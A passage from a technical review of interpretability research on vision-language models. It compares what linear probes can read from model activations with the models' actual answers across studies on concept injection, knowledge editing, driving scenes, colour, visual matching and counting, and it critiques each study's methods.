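The picture and text vectors may still have something in common. The picture vector for "pizza" leads the model to write the word "pizza", so later layers must connect that vector to the word. They may do so through a computation that takes the picture vector as input and can't use the text vector in its place.

When the picture showed the same concept that the researchers injected, Gemma reported seeing it in 87–99% of trials. It reported the concept as both seen and thought in only 9–13% of answers with injections at layer 33, and in about 1% at layer 37. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that perception absorbs the thought when the two agree.

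The comparison with other pictures makes this doubtful. When the picture showed an unrelated object, Gemma correctly reported both the object and the injected concept in 8.7% of trials at layer 33 and 2.7% at layer 37, about as rarely as when the concepts matched. At layer 33, correct reports were just as rare with a grey picture (8.0%), so the picture made little difference. At layer 37, they were much more common with a grey picture (34.7%), so a visible object seems to suppress reports of a thought at that layer whether or not it matches the injected concept. The high rate of "seen" reports is also unsurprising, since without any injection Gemma correctly named 147 of the 150 pictures.

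The reports also depended on the strength of the injection and on the prompt. With a grey picture, Gemma never reported seeing the text concept at α = 0.1, but did so in 51% of trials at 0.4. Removing the sentence stating that thoughts are separate from the picture raised the rate at the usual strength from 23% to 65%. If the prompt asked about the injection before asking what the model saw, correct reports fell to zero. Adding a vector at layer 45 that favoured "yes" brought them back to 38.7%, so the information was still there.

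The confusion also occurred when the prompt didn't mention thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma to caption 108 real photographs while they added the picture vector of an absent object at the image tokens. The object appeared in 87% of the captions. Yet when they asked Gemma whether the object was in the picture, it said "yes" only 12–19% of the time, compared with 7% without an injection. Unrelated or random vectors had a similar effect on that rate.

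### Does a new fact about a picture reach the name?

Another way to test for a shared concept is to change what the model "knows" through one modality and then ask about it through the other. This is like testing whether a new fact about Eric Blair is also applied to George Orwell. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, did this with knowledge editing, which changes a specific fact in a model without retraining it from scratch. After an edit, they asked about the fact using either the name alone or a picture with the name.

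Some edited models answered correctly with the picture and the name but went back to the old fact with the name alone. The table shows how often the new fact appeared in InstructBLIP after edits by three methods:

| Editing method | Name alone | Picture and name |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 28.1% | 99.6% |
| FiNE | 68.3% | 86.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.2% | 99.4% |

Fu and colleagues attribute the failures to separate neurons for each modality. They ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the answer and compared the top ones for different prompts. In InstructBLIP, the top neurons for the name alone and for the picture without the name had an overlap of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the name to the picture hardly changed the top neurons, with an overlap of 0.93. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between name and picture was larger, at around 0.3.

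The neurons can't explain all of this. SERAC, which had the biggest gap, stores new facts in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide when to use them, so its failures with names alone could be the classifier's failures. Fine-tuning had almost no gap, but it also greatly changed the model's answers to unrelated questions, so it may have succeeded by changing the model broadly. FiNE, which edits individual neurons, is the fairest test of the three, and its gap was moderate in InstructBLIP and only about 4 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5.

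It is also unclear whether the different neurons reflect different knowledge of the person or object, because adding any picture might change which neurons contribute most. Showing an irrelevant picture beside the name would help separate the two explanations.

Fu and colleagues' editing method provides a more direct test because it changes the neurons for each modality in turn. After they changed only the picture neurons, InstructBLIP gave the new fact for the name alone 86.7% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 did so 63.9% of the time, both far higher than one would expect if the knowledge were stored separately. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. After they changed only the text neurons, InstructBLIP gave the new fact for the picture and name together 60.7% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 did so 25.8% of the time, even though the prompt still contained the name.

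## When do the outputs merge concepts that the activations keep apart?

InternVL3.5-2B is a small open vision-language model. When researchers showed it pictures of a truck a few metres ahead and asked which blinker was on, it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A linear probe on its last activation before the answer was right 99.9% of the time, so the two kinds of picture were easy to separate from the activations even though the model's answers didn't distinguish them.

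At least four things could cause such a mismatch:

- The difference exists somewhere in the model, for instance in the patches over the truck, but never reaches the answer position, the last token before the answer.
- It reaches the answer position along a direction that the readout doesn't use.
- It affects the output, but a habit of giving one answer outweighs it.
- The probe has worked out the answer itself, from information that the model doesn't have in a usable form.

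### Pictures that differ in one respect

The blinker result comes from *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. The researchers used a driving simulator to make pictures that differed in only one thing, such as which blinker was on or which way a bicycle was moving. They tested five small models, one of them in two versions, on scenes from a simulated town that was not in the probes' training data.

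They distinguish perceptual failures from cognitive ones. The model answers badly in both, but a linear probe on its last layer succeeds only in cognitive failures. The table shows some of the results at the shortest distance.

| Model | Question | Answers | Probe at the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Which blinker is on? | 100% | 99.9% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Which blinker is on? | 50% | 99.9% |
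| Ovis2.5-2B | Which way is the bicycle moving? | 49% | 84.0% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 50% | 64.9% |

Ovis2.5's answers are equally bad for bicycles and pedestrians, but the probes suggest different causes. The bicycle's direction is mostly available at the last layer, while the pedestrian's is only weakly so. A better image encoder might help with pedestrians, but bicycles seem to need a better link between the visual information and the words.

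These probes read the last layer at the answer position, so the blinker information does get that far. Only a linear step remains, and the choice between the two words depends on their log ratio, (u_left − u_right) · h. A simple example shows how two of the remaining explanations differ. Suppose h is (1, 3) when the left blinker is on and (−1, 3) when the right one is. A probe that reads the first entry is always right. If u_left − u_right is (0, 1), the log ratio is 3 for both pictures, because the difference between them lies along a direction that has no effect on the choice. If it is (1, 1), the log ratio is 4 for the left blinker and 2 for the right. The difference now affects the log ratio, but a preference for "left" outweighs it, much as knowledge about lions outweighed the missing mane.

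Both models would always answer "left" and score 50%. Subtracting the preference of 3 for "left" would correct the second model's answers but not the first's, so calibration can distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers found another possible cause in the model's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. A picture of two barrels may raise the scores of both "Two" and fragments such as "tw", and a wrong answer may then score highest. In many cases, a simple classifier that used the scores of a few such tokens closed most of the gap between the model and the probe. In others, it found no useful tokens, so competition between tokens can't be the whole explanation.

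They also steered the models along the probes' directions while asking for a description. In InternVL3.5, this switched the blinker's side in 26 of 31 descriptions for at least one of the strengths they tried. The model can therefore connect this direction to "left" and "right" in a description, although it doesn't do so reliably when answering the question.

### Hard to read, then easy again

A failed probe can also mislead, because the information it misses may still be present. When the researchers averaged the patches at the end of InternVL3.5's image encoder, a probe identified the lit blinker only 53.9% of the time. In all the models, accuracy then rose sharply within one or two middle layers of the language model.

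In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested whether probes could decode objects' typical colours from the layers of several models. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as bananas, and made them grey. A grey banana contains no yellow, so a probe that outputs "yellow" has to rely on what the object is or looks like. They tested the probes on kinds of object that were not in the training data. Accuracy was 41.5% at the best layer of a CLIP encoder and 43.8% at the best layer of DINOv2, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour.

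The vision-language models Molmo and mPLUG-Owl each contain a version of CLIP's encoder that was changed by their training. Typical colour was harder to read from these versions than from the original CLIP encoder, and object identity was much harder. But in Molmo, colour was almost as easy to read at the first layer of the language model as in the original CLIP, and object identity recovered in later layers. In mPLUG-Owl, object identity recovered mostly in the connector. The encoder in a third model, PaliGemma, showed little change.

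The recovery depended on the pictures. When Chen and colleagues used blank pictures, the probes were barely more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. Since later stages can't add information about a picture, the changed encoders must have kept the distinctions in a form that a linear probe on averaged patches could not detect. A researcher who probed only the encoder might have concluded that the model had merged the concepts for good.

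The models' answers were a poor guide to what probes could read from their activations. The best probes on the language models' image tokens identified an object's typical colour 42.7% of the time in Molmo and 43.2% in PaliGemma. When asked for that colour directly, Molmo was right 44.5% of the time and PaliGemma only 4.1%. Always giving the same one of the ten colours would have scored at least 6.8%, so PaliGemma's low answer score probably reflects how it handles the question more than what it represents about colour.

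When asked instead what colour the object in the picture was, none of the three models answered "grey" more than 23.4% of the time. Answering "yellow" for a grey banana would clearly be habit overriding a visible difference. But some of the other answers may have been reasonable, since a dark object in a grey picture can look black.

### Matching across two pictures

Most comparisons between probes and answers make the model look worse because the probe often gets help that the model does not, such as the exact location of the object in question. Zhang (2026) removed this advantage in *Seen but Unsaid* and tested several of the possible explanations on the same questions.

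Each question used two pictures. The first had a marked reference, the second had four candidates labelled A to D, and the model had to choose the candidate that matched the reference. There were three kinds of match:

- an exact copy of a shape in a new place, either a random squiggle or a shape with a name
- the same point in another view of the same scene
- the corresponding part of a different object of the same category, such as the same ear on another cat

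Zhang tested six models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on squiggles and on different objects. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| | Squiggles | Different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 41% | 44% |
| Answers after calibration | 43% | 46% |
| Probe at the answer position | 64% | 43% |
| Readout at the locations to be compared | 100% | 60% |

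The readout in the last row has an advantage because it is told where the reference and the candidates are. On squiggles, it was almost perfect as early as the image encoder's output, because an exact copy has the same pixels as the original. The 100% therefore reflects the input and doesn't show that the language model has matched anything. The probe at the answer position is a fairer comparison because the model answers from that position.

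To calibrate the answers, Zhang trained a small classifier on the model's log-probabilities for the four letters. On squiggles, the probe was still 21.3 percentage points ahead of the calibrated answers, so a preference for certain letters can't explain the gap. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, calibration did close the gap for shapes with names.

The gap between probe and answers was almost the same for shapes with names as for squiggles, so the lack of a name probably doesn't explain why models fail on squiggles. Qwen3-VL-8B could name the reference shape, and it could find the letter of a named shape. Combining the two steps would have given about 82% accuracy, but its actual accuracy was only 63%.

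Zhang also checked whether the probes depended on the pictures. When Zhang replaced both pictures with plain grey, the probe at the answer position was right at most 31.5% of the time. Zhang then kept the drawn markers and made everything else grey. For matching points between two views in InternVL3.5-8B, the readout with known locations still scored 78.0%, compared with 80.4% on the full pictures. Because the markers alone were nearly enough to get the answer, Zhang removed them from the pictures used for the last row of the table.

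The model fails at different steps in the two columns. For different objects, a readout can find the match in the image tokens, but a probe at the answer position is no more accurate than the model's own answers, so the information apparently never reaches that position. For squiggles, the match does reach the answer position, but the model still gives the wrong letter.

To test whether the readout used the squiggle information, Zhang edited the activation at the answer position. Removing the component along the probe's directions, or doubling or quadrupling it, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, no more than the same edits did along random directions. This is consistent with the information lying along a direction that the readout doesn't use.

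However, this evidence is limited because no edit at that layer had much effect. Pushing the activation directly towards another letter's output vector switched only 2.8–3.8% of the answers on squiggles, compared with at most 0.4% for random directions. The probe may also have combined several weak traces of the comparison into an answer that the model itself never computes.

### The comparison step and its repair

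These models encode each picture separately, so any comparison has to happen in the language model. Because of the causal mask, the tokens for the candidates in the second picture have to attend to those for the reference in the first. Zhang searched for attention heads that do this and found 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B.

Blocking these heads was a poor test because it pushed about half of Qwen's final activations for squiggles outside their normal range, so Zhang instead spread the heads' attention evenly over the first picture, keeping the total the same. Qwen's accuracy fell by 17.2 points on squiggles, to about chance, and by 32.2 points on matching points between views. Interfering with other sets of heads never lowered accuracy by more than 6.8 points in either model. But accuracy on different objects fell by only 2.2 points, so the model was hardly using these heads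 there.

The heads also became less selective as the task got harder. For squiggles in Qwen, the right candidate directed 10.4 times as much attention to the reference as the wrong candidates did. The ratio was 1.9 for two views of the same point and 1.3 for different objects. The marker on the reference was part of the problem because it attracted attention from every candidate. When Zhang drew similar markers at the wrong candidates' matching points, much of their attention moved there. Sharpening the heads' attention didn't improve accuracy.

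Zhang then trained only the weights that determine where these heads attend, about 0.02% of the model, on 2,000 questions about different objects. Accuracy rose by 28.3 points in Qwen and 25.1 in InternVL.

| Weights trained | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| comparison heads | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% |
| attention in all layers, with slightly more trained weights | 79.2% | 72.8% |

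The image encoder stayed frozen, so it must already have supplied enough information for these better answers. The results are weaker evidence that the comparison heads are special, because training random heads worked almost as well. Zhang had set a target difference of more than 3 points, which InternVL missed. Training the comparison heads also reduced InternVL's accuracy on squiggles from 52.6% to 36.6%.

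Transplanting attention patterns gives better evidence about the heads. Zhang copied the heads' patterns from the model trained in all layers into the untrained model. This recovered 35–51% of the improvement in Qwen and 21–30% in InternVL, while random heads recovered at most 7%. But putting the untrained model's patterns into the trained model removed only 13–17% of the improvement in Qwen and 2–5% in InternVL, below the 25% minimum that Zhang had set in advance for calling a set of heads necessary. The heads are therefore one of several mechanisms that improve comparison in the trained models.

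### When a simple classifier beats the model

The same kind of problem can arise when a model has to compare many pictures. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) uses puzzles in which six pictures follow a rule, such as showing a person jumping on a motorcycle, and six do not. The model has to decide whether a thirteenth picture follows the rule.

They compared the models with a very simple classifier. It averages the image encoder's vectors for the six pictures that follow the rule (c₁) and the six that don't (c₂), and decides that the new picture q follows the rule if

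cos(q, c₁) > cos(q, c₂)

The accuracy of this classifier is called the linear separability ceiling, although a model can exceed it. Eight models were tested on two datasets with eight prompt formats, giving 128 combinations. Most models did not do significantly better than the classifier. Phi 3.5 Vision, for example, was right 59.0% of the time on one dataset, compared with 84.0% for the classifier. Qwen2.5-VL 72B did better than the classifier, with 93.6% compared with 86.8%.

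Vompa and colleagues say a model has an "alignment gap" if it doesn't significantly beat the classifier. This includes models that match the classifier, so a gap doesn't always mean that a model leaves information unused. Prompt layout also matters. Phi's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 79.4% when the prompt grouped the pictures by category at the end.

In 29 of the 128 combinations, the models tended to be right when a similar classifier on the language model's final image activations was wrong, and wrong when it was right. Vompa and colleagues suggest that these models guess something other than what they perceive to be right. A simpler explanation is that no later layer uses the final activations at the image positions, so they have no effect on the answer.

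Their best evidence for unused information comes from adding a few trainable vectors after the images. Because of the causal mask, these vectors can't change the image activations, yet they raised Phi's accuracy on the first dataset to 94.2%. On the second dataset, about what people do with objects, they raised accuracy only from 52.1% to 63.2%, still short of the classifier's 71.9%. Training small additions to the model's weights raised it to 78.6%. The image activations were good enough in both cases, but the second task apparently required changes to how the model processes them.

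### Does the model have the right count?

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* whether models that miscount objects still represent the correct number. They tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on five sets of pictures that each showed one to nine objects. They trained separate probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict the true count, the model's answer, and whether that answer was wrong. Most kinds of probe predicted the true count well, and almost perfectly in Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes could also read the true count at earlier layers than the model's answer.

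El-Shangiti and colleagues then compared the directions that the two probes used. Their score is the average of the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂, where the columns of U₁ are the main directions of the true-count probe and those of U₂ are the main directions of the answer probe. It is 1 if both probes use the same subspace and 0 if their subspaces are at right angles. The scores were close to 0 for the nonlinear probes and higher for the linear ones. They conclude that the correct count is only weakly connected to the directions behind the answer.

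This comparison is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two nonlinear probes trained on the same labels can learn very different weights if they start from different random values, and that alone could produce a low score. The score would mean more if two probes for the true count were well aligned with each other.

The researchers also steered InternVL2-1B from the direction for its own answer towards the direction for the true count. On one set of pictures, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while random directions didn't help. The probe's direction can therefore influence the answer. But the researchers needed to know the true count to choose the direction, so accuracy could have risen even if the model had no information about that count.

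A more practical test used only the model's own activations. When the error probe flagged an answer, the researchers told the model it was definitely wrong and asked again. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average and by up to 15.6.

Some of the gain could come from elimination. With one of nine numbers ruled out, a random guess is right one time in eight. InternVL2-1B got 73.5% of the pictures wrong on the set with varied colours and shapes, so a perfect error probe followed by guessing would have added 9.2 points. The actual gain was 5.3 points, so the model need not have had the right count. On the same pictures, InternVL2-4B would have gained 8.2 points by guessing but actually gained 15.6, which is better evidence that it had the right count. But asking it again about every picture worked just as well, with a gain of 16.2 points.

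More capable models also make counting errors that aren't purely perceptual. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,586 photographs with decoys that can lead to a wrong count, and frontier models were right less than 50% of the time. A cue about how to count raised accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 points, so the models could often do the intended count but didn't do it without the cue. This gap was often larger for more capable models and larger thinking budgets. The test used only the models' outputs, so it doesn't show which internal step goes wrong.

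### What a probe can find on its own

Control tasks for probes test whether a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. They don't show whether the model has learned anything, because even a network with random weights passes on information about its input.

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, probed eight language models that read text descriptions of geometric sketches. The probes had to identify the relation between two elements, such as parallel or tangent. They scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing gives about 0.13. Probes on the same architectures with random weights scored only 0.17 to 0.22 lower. When probes had to identify a property of the whole sketch, whether its constraints leave parts free to move, they scored about 0.73 on the trained models and about 0.68 on the random ones.

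Almost all of the second result was therefore available without any training. When asked to name the relation between two elements, the models scored between 0.03 and 0.34. A researcher who looked only at the probe results and the models' answers might have attributed the whole difference to knowledge that the models failed to use.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors come from unused information, while trying to allow for imperfect probes. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used probes to look for evidence of the object and of the correct answer in the image tokens. They found both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

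To get a lower bound, the researchers made the evidence less visible, for example by blurring the object. Let m be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original picture, and q the same share after the change. If the probe comes up empty at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it does after the change, then

m ≥ (1 − share of errors with evidence) × q

and so

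share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − m/q

This gives at least 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For LLaVA, m is 0.156, which implies a q of about 0.69. The probe therefore still detected apparent evidence in about 31% of the altered pictures, either because some evidence remained or because the probe was using other cues. Veikherman and colleagues also gave the probe the object's location. Many of these errors may therefore be failures to find the right object and bring its colour to the answer position, and directing more attention to the object corrected some of them.

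Sometimes a model represents parts of a solution but not the whole. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models a grid of cards with prices, weights, colours and lists of compatible cards, and asked them to choose a set that met all the constraints. With eight cards, Gemma 3 27B read every fact correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but only 19.75% of the sets it chose were valid.

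The gap remained even when the model saw the full grid while answering the questions about individual facts. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered all of these questions correctly for 362 of 400 grids, but chose a valid set for only 5.8% of those 362. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had more difficulty choosing the right cards than finding them. It was right 97.5% of the time when the prompt described the right cards and asked for their labels, but only 12.25% of the time when it had to work out which cards to choose.

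Linear probes at the last token of the prompt partly predicted whether a given card belonged to the solution. With eight cards, they ranked a grid in which the card belonged above one in which it didn't about 70% of the time (chance is 50%). This falls far short of identifying the full solution. Even a probe that was right about each card 80% of the time would get all eight right only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time if its errors were independent. A probe could also do fairly well using a simple cue, such as the number of other cards compatible with a given card. For these reasons, Dai and colleagues don't take the probes as evidence that the model has solved the problem internally.

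They also made one card outside the solution look attractive and kept the cases where this changed the model's answer from right to wrong. Then they inserted activations from the original run into the run with the changed card. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B with four cards, replacing the activations for the whole prompt at layer 24 produced a valid answer in 88% of cases. After subtracting the effect of activations from an unrelated grid, replacing only the image positions recovered 37% and only the text positions 36%, so the relevant difference was spread over both by that layer. At layer 27, replacing the activations for the whole prompt recovered only 3%. The inserted activations came from a run that ended in the right answer and may already have contained that answer, so the recovery doesn't show that the model had found the solution in the run that failed.
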